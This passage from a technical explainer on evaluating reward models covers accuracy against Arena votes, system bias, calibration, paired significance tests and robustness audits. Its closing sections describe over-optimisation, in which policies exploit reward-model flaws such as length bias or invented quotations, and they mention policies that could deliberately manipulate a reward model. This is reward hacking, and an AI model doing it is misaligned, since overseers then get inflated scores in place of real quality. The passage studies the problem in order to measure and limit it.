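This calculation probably overestimates the number of battles needed, because it treats every mismatch with a vote as the reward model's error. Some of the noise comes from voters, and a judge that tracks majority taste avoids it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human favourite, they checked how many judgements were needed to identify that favourite at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only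 25 judgements for 22 of the pairs, while 50 or more human votes were needed for eight pairs.

### When errors favour one system

The averaging argument fails if the reward model's errors depend on which system wrote the answer. Let $a_A$ be the chance that the reward model matches a vote for A, and $a_B$ the chance that it matches a vote for B. Then

$$\hat{w} = w\,a_A + (1-w)(1-a_B)$$

Three reward models can have the same accuracy and disagree about the systems, even though people prefer A in 60% of battles throughout:

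| Errors | Matches votes for A | Matches votes for B | Overall accuracy | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 65% | 65% | 65% | 53% |
| Favour B's style | 55% | 80% | 65% | 41% |
| Favour A's style | 75% | 50% | 65% | 65% |

In the middle row, the reward model wrongly ranks B first, and more battles make that result look more certain. A reward model with high accuracy can still make this error. If people prefer A in 52% of battles, a reward model that matches 85% of votes for A and 95% of votes for B is 90% accurate but gives A a win rate of only 47%.

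The program that picks longer answers is an extreme case. It matches 59.8% of votes because voters often choose the longer answer, but it rewards every system that writes at length and puts a third of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. Eurus seems to have a milder form of the same problem. In battles that the shorter answer won, it picked the winner only 39.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for ArmoRM. This would help explain why ArmoRM ranks systems better despite agreeing with slightly fewer votes.

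Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, measured such favouritism directly. They ran 48 judges, eight of them reward models, on answers from 63 systems to the same 500 prompts. They then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's for the 59 systems that appear in both. For each system, they took the average gap between its win rates according to the judge and according to people, after correcting for any general tendency to exaggerate. A judge's system bias is the standard deviation of those gaps, so 0 means that it treats all systems alike. The first column of figures below repeats each model's agreement with PPE votes:

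| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Kendall correlation | System bias | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 0.82 | 0.085 | 1.84 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 62.2% | 0.78 | 0.100 | 2.46 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 0.76 | 0.092 | 1.84 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.63 | 0.138 | 2.49 |

Of the four, URM agreed with the fewest votes but ranked systems best. Its ranking was about as good as that of the best judge in the study, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Eurus had the largest bias and the worst ranking. Across all the judges, those with more system bias tended to rank systems worse (correlation −0.56). The human votes came from similar but not identical prompts, so part of the measured bias may come from the difference in prompts.

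Most judges shared some biases. They tended to overrate the language model Athene-70B, often placing it first. They also tended to underrate GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

Decisiveness measures how much a judge exaggerates leads. A value of 1 means no exaggeration, and at a value of 2 a human win rate of 80% becomes 90%. All eight reward models scored above 1, so they widened the gaps between systems, whereas independent errors would have narrowed them. To explain this, Gera and colleagues suggest that people's differing tastes may pull human win rates towards 50% and that judges may recognise strong systems by superficial cues, but they could not tell which matters more. Whatever the cause, exaggerating a lead makes it easier to rank systems from few answers, provided the judge favours the system people prefer.

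Language models acting as judges can fail badly at ranking systems as humans do. In Han and Kim's experiment, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking was 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite, 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. With nine systems, the drop from 0.89 to 0.67 means that only four more pairs were ordered differently from the human ranking. The larger Claude models' preferences are further from those of Arena voters, but their verdicts are not necessarily less correct. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than voters did, and on 16 of the 23 clear pairs it did not reliably identify the human favourite even with the largest samples.

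Adding judges helps less if they share errors. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each battle has only one vote, and when a voter makes an odd choice, every competent judge disagrees with it. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which system people preferred, so voter noise probably explains much of the overlap.

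Researchers can sometimes correct a biased win rate. If they know $a_A$ and $a_B$, they can solve the equation above for $w$:

$$w = \frac{\hat{w} + a_B - 1}{a_A + a_B - 1}$$

For the reward model that favours B's style, this gives 0.21/0.35, which recovers the true 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a bias correction that uses a human-labelled calibration set. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, a tenth of a collection of Arena comparisons served as the calibration set, and the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six systems.

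### Are the margins calibrated?

Accuracy and rank correlations ignore how confident a reward model is. A reward model is calibrated if people's actual preference rates match those that its margins imply. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two over bins of pairs with similar implied probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

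Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$. If a reward model is 95% confident on the pairs in a bin but right on only 75% of them, that bin has a gap of 20 points. Its Brier score on those pairs is 0.23, while a forecast of 75% would score 0.19.

The raw margins of open reward models can't all be calibrated to the same standard. The typical margins that *reward-lens* reports imply probabilities above 98% for a Skywork model but only 50.5% to 52.5% for ArmoRM. But ArmoRM matches 90% of RewardBench labels and 61% of Arena votes, about as many as the 2024 Skywork models, which match 93% to 94% and 57% to 62%. Unless their margins on the RewardBench and Arena pairs are far from typical, the Skywork models are overconfident and ArmoRM is underconfident.

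Multiplying all margins by one constant, fitted to held-out human choices, would correct much of this without changing any ranking. The right constant depends on whose choices the model should predict. A reward model calibrated to verified labels will be overconfident about single votes, because voters often disagree.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. It converted the scores of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives answer $i$ probability $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ of being best. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model's benchmark rank is not a reliable guide to its calibration.

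Training can improve both calibration and accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench for an untrained 32B language model, and errors of 10.6% and 5.2% for two reward models of the same size. Accuracy was 69.6% for the untrained model and 81.0% and 90.9% for the two reward models. The paper grouped scores into only three levels (bad, normal and good) before measuring the error. Both papers use benchmark labels, so neither tests whether a 75% prediction matches the choices of 75% of people. The curve Bai and colleagues found for their own reward models is more direct evidence of this.

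### Evidence from writing

Rankings over mixed prompts can hide weaknesses in one domain. Writing is a useful test because a program can check a word limit but not the quality of a story.

Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, built a writing benchmark called WEval. Each prompt has five requirements covering content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full prompt and then four versions with one to four of the requirements removed. WEval treats the resulting order, from no requirements dropped to four, as the correct ranking. The correlation below is Kendall's, as a percentage:

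| Judge | Kendall | Answer pairs in wrong order | Rankings exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 8.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge | 93.6 | 3.2% | 78.7% |
| Specialised 7B reward model | 94.6 | 2.7% | 78.0% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 2.2% | 79.4% |

The specialised model had an advantage because Ren and colleagues trained it on pairs made the same way as the test pairs. This can't fully explain Skywork's gap, since the 72B language model did almost as well without that training. The result also depends on which model writes the answers. With answers from GPT-4o, the Llama-based Skywork model rose to 82.8 and the specialised model fell to 92.5.

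WEval's correct ranking comes from how its builders made the answers, not from readers' preferences. The human annotators' high score shows that people can see which answers ignore more requirements, but it doesn't show which answers they would rather read.

Two studies with human ratings suggest that taste is much harder to predict, but both tested language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and automatic ratings of human-written stories on 11 qualities. Kendall's correlation was highest for elaboration (0.31) and almost zero for surprise (0.01), which the paper calls a severe misalignment. Ignoring ties, though, a correlation of 0.31 means that the judge orders about 65% of story pairs as people do, which is close to Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% agreement with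 Arena votes. Athene-RM-70B's Kendall correlation in PPE is much higher, at 0.82, largely because it compares averages over many battles instead of single texts.

*HoWToBench* (2026), another writing benchmark, found correlations above 0.5 among its automatic judges, although some of those judges correlated very poorly with human experts. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.67.

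### Which measure suits which use

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a companion article to PPE, suggests using accuracy for tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, and Spearman's correlation for tasks that rank models. This fits the arithmetic above, but each use has further requirements.

When a reward model is used to rank systems, its correlation with human rankings should be measured on systems about as close in quality as those the developer wants to compare. A reward model that separates GPT-4o from Llama-3-8B may still fail to rank two versions of the same model correctly. System bias matters more than accuracy for this use, because extra battles reduce random error but not bias.

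Filtering data depends on single judgements, so averaging can't offset a weak reward model's errors. A developer who keeps the best of several answers to each prompt needs a reward model that is highly accurate on answers from the model that wrote them. A developer who keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than a set margin also needs the reward model to be calibrated. A cut-off of 1.1 guarantees labels that are right at least 75% of the time, on average, only if the formula converts margins into accurate probabilities.

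Training a policy also relies on comparisons between answers from one model, so accuracy on such answers is more relevant than a ranking of 20 different systems. (A later section examines which measure best predicts training results.) With a KL penalty, the size of the margins also matters, because overconfident scores move the policy further than the evidence supports. Comparing the trained policy with its starting point is again a system-level task, but the reward model used in training is unreliable for it. Training has moved the policy towards answers that this reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates, so the reward model's errors now favour the trained policy.

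## Testing whether one reward model is better than another

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, with a score of 84.1. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model that acts as a judge, is second with 82.1. Developers can use a significance test to assess whether the Skywork model would also do better on new prompts of the same kind.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. Each model has a true score, its average over the whole supply, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. A significance test assumes that two models have the same true score and works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a gap is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. (It is not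 the probability that the models are equally good.)

Real benchmarks are not random samples. Malik and colleagues checked about 3,000 prompts by hand and kept 1,865, so "the same kind" means prompts that would pass the same checks.

### Standard errors

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would vary from one sample of prompts to another. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, it is

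$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Skywork model scores 66.3% on the 160 prompts with precise instructions, so the standard error is 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 59% to 74%.

RewardBench 2 averages six domains with equal weight. For $K$ such domains, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \dots + \mathrm{SE}_K^2}$$

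The last column below is an approximation calculated from the published scores, not a result from Malik and colleagues. The calculation treats the Ties score as a proportion, although the score is a weighted combination of two checks, and treats the two models' results as independent.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-V2 | LMUnit | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 87.2 | −2.6 | 2.3 |
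| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 90.1 | −8.9 | 4.9 |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Each model's average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between them. The lead of 2.0 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.19 and a 95% interval from −1 to 5 points.

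The small domains cause most of this uncertainty. Precise instructions, mathematics and ties contain 24% of the prompts but contribute 91% of the variance of the Skywork average. The lead also comes almost entirely from precise instructions, where the Skywork model got 19 more of the 160 prompts right, which adds 2.0 points to its average. Over the other five domains, the two models average 87.7 and 87.6.

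These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many benchmarks are too small for this, including large ones made of small subtasks. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions. If a model got all 102 prompts in a domain right, the ordinary interval would have no width, while the Wilson interval would run from 96.4% to 100%.

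The objection matters most for single domains and borderline results. With 100 questions, the ordinary interval is roughly a tenth too narrow, and correcting it would not change the conclusion about a gap of 1.3 standard errors.

### Paired tests

The calculation above ignores the fact that both models judged the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, so an unlucky selection lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two models on each question. For the difference between average scores $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$,

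$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{s}_A, \bar{s}_B)$$

The more the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty about the gap.

McNemar's test applies this idea to right-or-wrong results. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only model A gets right and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is like a coin toss, and

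$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is the lead in standard errors. Take two invented cases with 1,865 prompts, in which A gets 1,400 right and B gets 1,363:

| Case | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 1,280 | 120 | 83 | 382 | 2.6 | 0.009 |
| Many disagreements | 1,160 | 240 | 203 | 262 | 1.8 | 0.08 |

Model A leads by 37 prompts, or 2.0 points, in both cases. An unpaired test would give z = 1.4 for both, but the lead is significant only in the first case under the paired test.

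McNemar's test counts every prompt equally, so it doesn't suit an average over unequal domains. The paired bootstrap does:

1. Record both models' results on every prompt.
2. Within each domain, draw as many prompts as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both models.
3. Recompute both overall scores, with the benchmark's own weights, and take the difference.
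4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval, and the gap is significant if that interval excludes zero.

*Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) uses this bootstrap procedure for benchmarks made of several subsets. The procedure would also work for the Ties score because it needs no formula for the standard error. However, it doesn't resolve the objection from Bowyer and colleagues, who found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow on small samples.

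A permutation test starts from the idea that if two models are equally good, swapping their names on any prompt should make no difference:

1. Compute the difference between the models' results on each prompt, and add the differences up.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt, and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
3. Add the differences up again, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these totals that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

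A lead of 37 or more in either direction occurs in about 1% of shuffles when there are 203 disagreements, and in about 9% when there are 443. The test works equally well on margins or ratings.

The choice between these tests rarely matters. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five versions in simulations, and all had false-positive rates within about a percentage point of the intended 5%. But the tests can disagree on borderline results. For two language models 0.46 points apart on a test of 10,042 questions, one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054.

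Pairing matters much more. Across 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that an unpaired test would typically need 2.15 times as many questions. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for sample size is paired.)

Developers can use the same arithmetic to plan a benchmark. To detect a true gap $\delta$ 80% of the time at the 5% level, when the models disagree on a share $d$ of prompts, they need about

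$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

For a gap of 2 points, that is about 2,100 prompts if the models disagree on 11% of them, as in the first invented case, and about 4,700 if they disagree on 24%, as in the second. RewardBench 2 has fewer prompts than either case requires.

### What published tables leave out

Malik and colleagues rank 21 reward models to a tenth of a point in their main table, but give no confidence intervals or significance tests there. Adjacent models in the table differ by at most 2.0 points. In PPE, Frick and colleagues compute confidence intervals to see which language models a reward model can tell apart. Miller notes that Chatbot Arena popularized error bars for its ratings, but that they remain rare on question-and-answer benchmarks.

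Even standard errors for each model would not be enough, because a paired test also needs the number of disagreements or the correlation between the two models' results. A leaderboard that omits results for each prompt leaves out this information. The Skywork model's lead over LMUnit would be significant if the correlation were 0.55 or higher in every domain, but not if it were 0.3. Kotawala found correlations between 0.45 and 0.99 for neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so the lead may or may not be significant.

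Miller suggests that papers report the number of questions, the standard error of each score, and the difference and correlation for each pair of models. For open-weight models, readers can also run both models themselves, which takes computing time but gives them every result.

### Related answers and shared sources

All of these tests assume that the items are independent. In PPE's correctness half, each of the 2,555 questions supplies five pairs of answers, and a reward model that misjudges one pair may well misjudge the others. If each question supplies $m$ pairs and the correlation between results on the same question is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

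$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

At 61% accuracy, 12,775 independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. If results for the five pairs from each question had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.64 points. If all five pairs always gave the same result, it would be 0.96 points, the same as for 2,555 independent pairs. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where the corrected standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Treating each question as a unit, for example by resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, accounts for the correlation.

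Prompts can also share a source, such as an older dataset. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 different templates, scores varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu suggests estimating that variation from earlier results on other questions.

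A comparison between two models needs more questions when the lead itself varies between sources. In one of Kotawala's examples, two language models were 6.6 points apart on a test with 12,032 questions. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But the lead was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the number needed to 13,621.

The original RewardBench draws on 23 sources, and the correctness half of PPE draws on five. Their results give a fairly precise estimate of the gap between two reward models on further prompts from those sources. For a new source, the effective sample size is closer to the number of sources than to the number of prompts.

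### Comparing many models at once

With 20 reward models there are 190 possible pairs. If all 20 were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still declare about nine or ten of those gaps significant. Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 190 comparisons would need a p-value below 0.00026.
- Holm's method does the same for the smallest p-value, then divides by one fewer for the next smallest, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences.
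- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits their expected share of all the gaps declared significant. With $L$ tests in order of p-value, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/L$, and accepts the first $k$.

The Skywork model's lead on precise instructions is the largest of the six domain gaps in the table above. Its unpaired p-value of 0.03 would be significant for a single comparison, but it fails all three corrections. The lead on safety is less than half as large, but its p-value is about 0.0006 and it passes all three.

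Correcting for multiple comparisons usually removes only the weakest results. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) made 30 comparisons between its model for choosing research steps and a general language model. Of these, 28 were significant before Holm's correction and 26 after.

The top score in a long list of reward models is probably somewhat too high, because picking the highest score favors models that did well by chance. Suppose 20 models have the same true score, and their benchmark scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.1 points. The highest benchmark score will on average be about 2 points above the true score. The effect is smaller for real models because they are tested on the same prompts, which makes their errors partly correlated.

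### Training runs and repeated judgements

Tests on prompts compare two trained reward models. To conclude that one training method is better than another, researchers also have to account for the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training data, because the same method with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and researchers train each recipe $k$ times, the standard error of the gap between recipes is roughly

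$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

In the invented case with few disagreements, the standard error from prompts alone is 0.76 points. If $s$ is 0.8, then with one run per recipe the total standard error is 1.36 and z falls from 2.6 to 1.5. With five runs per recipe, z is 2.2.

Many claims about reward models rest on single runs, including the comparison between the two versions of the 2024 Skywork models. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, but for each combination of base model and data they report only the best one across seeds and settings, which favours combinations that had more attempts. Their finding that mixing the Skywork and Tulu data helps is more convincing than any single result, because the mixture gave the highest average for all five of the smaller base models. If the three datasets were equally good, the probability of this happening by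 chance would be about 1 in 243, or somewhat higher because the models share test prompts.

Generative judges add another source of noise because they may give a different verdict each time. Miller recommends asking several times and averaging. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice reduces the variance of a score by a third, and no amount of repetition reduces it by more than two thirds.

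### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses paired tests to check whether a reward model's confidence in the right answer drops when irrelevant details change. Five of the changes affect the prompt: extra emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five rewrite the answers by lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, replacing words with synonyms, translating them, or both translating and restructuring them.

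The null hypothesis is that a change has no systematic effect on the reward model's confidence, and the alternative is that it lowers it. The audit works as follows:

1. For each preference pair, convert the margin into the probability that the chosen answer is better, before and after the change. The difference is the drop in confidence.
2. Divide the average drop by its standard error to get a test statistic.
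3. Reverse the signs of the drops at random, many times. The p-value comes from how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the real one.
4. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. This is Cohen's d, a measure of effect size.
5. Correct for the ten tests with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is more lenient towards the group of changes, to prompts or to answers, in which real effects seem more common.

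An average drop of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.15 gives an effect size of 0.4. The test statistic is 4 on 100 pairs and 40 on 10,000 pairs, but the effect size is 0.4 in both cases. Zang and colleagues count a reward model as unsuitable only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set in advance.

They audited 26 models on RM-Bench. These are some of the effect sizes on its chat pairs, where a positive number means that confidence fell and an asterisk marks a significant fall:

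| Reward model | Web link | Longer answers | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | −0.07 | 0.40* | 0.39* | 0.21* | 0.39* |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.12 | 0.35* | 0.50* |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.24* | 0.45* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.21* | −0.04 | 0.26* | 0.44* | 0.44* |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
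| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26* | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.45* | 0.55* |

Only four of the 26 models, including both 27B Skywork models, showed no significant fall under any of the ten changes. The highest scorer on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, fell significantly under six. Nearly every model had trouble with synonyms and translation. Falls were much rarer on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

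Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning. That is plausible, but RM-Bench's right and wrong answers sometimes differ by a single word, so a rewrite could obscure the error that separates them, in which case lower confidence would be correct.

The test also detects only drops in confidence. The V2 Llama model's confidence rose considerably when answers became longer or gained Markdown, but the audit doesn't count this as a fault, even though it is also a response to form.

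The asterisks also don't show which of two models is more robust. An effect of 0.11 is significant for Qwen3-8B, but an effect of 0.19 is not significant for the second version of the 27B Skywork model, presumably because the correction depends on each model's other results. Comparing two reward models would require testing the difference between their drops on the same pairs.

To check whether the audit's results mattered in practice, the team trained policies with ten of the reward models, five that the audit had rated low-risk and five high-risk. The higher-risk models tended to produce worse policies when training included changes similar to those in the audit (Spearman's correlation −0.88). However, ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely.

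### When a significant gap reflects a shared bias

On PPE's human votes, Eurus-RM-7B scored 62.0% and ArmoRM 60.6%. Even without pairing the two models' results on each vote, the 1.4-point gap over 16,038 votes is 2.6 standard errors. It would still be more than 2 standard errors if a third of the votes were ties, which don't count. By the usual standard, Eurus is significantly better at predicting these votes.

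That conclusion is fragile because two teams can get different scores for the same model, which no test on prompts can detect. In Liu and colleagues' own run, Eurus scored below ArmoRM, so the difference between the teams' runs was larger than the significant gap between the two models.

Even if Eurus's lead is real, it may not mean that Eurus judges quality better. Eurus did much worse than ArmoRM in battles that the shorter answer won, so its whole lead comes from battles that the longer answer won. The overall scores imply that Eurus matched about 77% of the votes in those battles and ArmoRM about 63%.

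A statistically significant gap between two reward models can come from a bias that one of them shares with voters. Eurus may agree with voters more often because, like them, it prefers longer answers. Collecting more votes would make its lead more significant without making it a better judge of answers.

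## Over-optimisation against a reward model

Over-optimisation means pushing a reward model's score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model's preference for long answers affects its scores on almost any prompt, so a large enough test can reveal it before training starts. Other errors affect so few answers that they hardly change a benchmark score, and they become common only when a policy is optimised for high scores.

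Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation that raises its score by 5 points, and all other answers to the prompt score about the same. In a benchmark of 1,000 preference pairs, about two pairs would contain such an answer, so the flaw would cost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. Optimisation makes it far more common:

| Use of the reward model | Share of final answers with the flaw |
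|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.5$ | 96% |

The last two rows use the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{5/\beta}$. The reward model is the same in every row. A known bias such as length also grows under optimisation, but developers can measure it in advance and subtract a penalty for it, which they can't do for a flaw they have never seen.

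### Lucky noise and unfamiliar answers

Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve around zero. If quality has variance $V_q$ and the noise has variance $V_n$, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_n}$$

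With $V_q = 1$ and $V_n = 0.5$, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4. Under this kind of noise, optimising for a higher score widens the gap between score and expected quality but never lowers expected quality.

Quality can fall when the policy moves to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

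### The experiment with a gold reward model

To see where quality peaks, researchers need many judgements at many stages of optimisation, which is expensive with people. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model, whose scores count as true quality for the purposes of the experiment:

1. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. It always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred.
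2. The team trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
3. They optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model and compared the scores with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

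The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues link the lucky noise to $\alpha$, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute most of $\beta$ to unfamiliar answers.

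The formulas are empirical, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the team chose after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

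With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gold score there is 1.25. To find the corresponding n, use the formula for the divergence of best-of-n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For large n the last term is almost 1, so $\log n$ is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400. The same coefficients give the rest of the curve:

| n | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
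|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is very flat. Sampling 64 answers captures 92% of the possible gain, and sampling 60,000 does hardly better. In this example, over-optimisation mostly wastes computation, at least for best-of-n at any practical n.

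For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, and the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8, when $d$ is 4.5 and the KL divergence is 20. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because each update starts from an already altered policy. A KL divergence of 6 therefore corresponds to different amounts of improvement for the two methods. The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

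Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not raise it.

A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit a reward model faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

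### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model is a reward model too, so the experiment treats its scoring errors as real differences in quality. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, so an answer that exploits a flaw they share would count as an improvement. Human labellers would not share flaws that come from the architecture, so over-optimisation against real preferences may begin earlier than these curves suggest.

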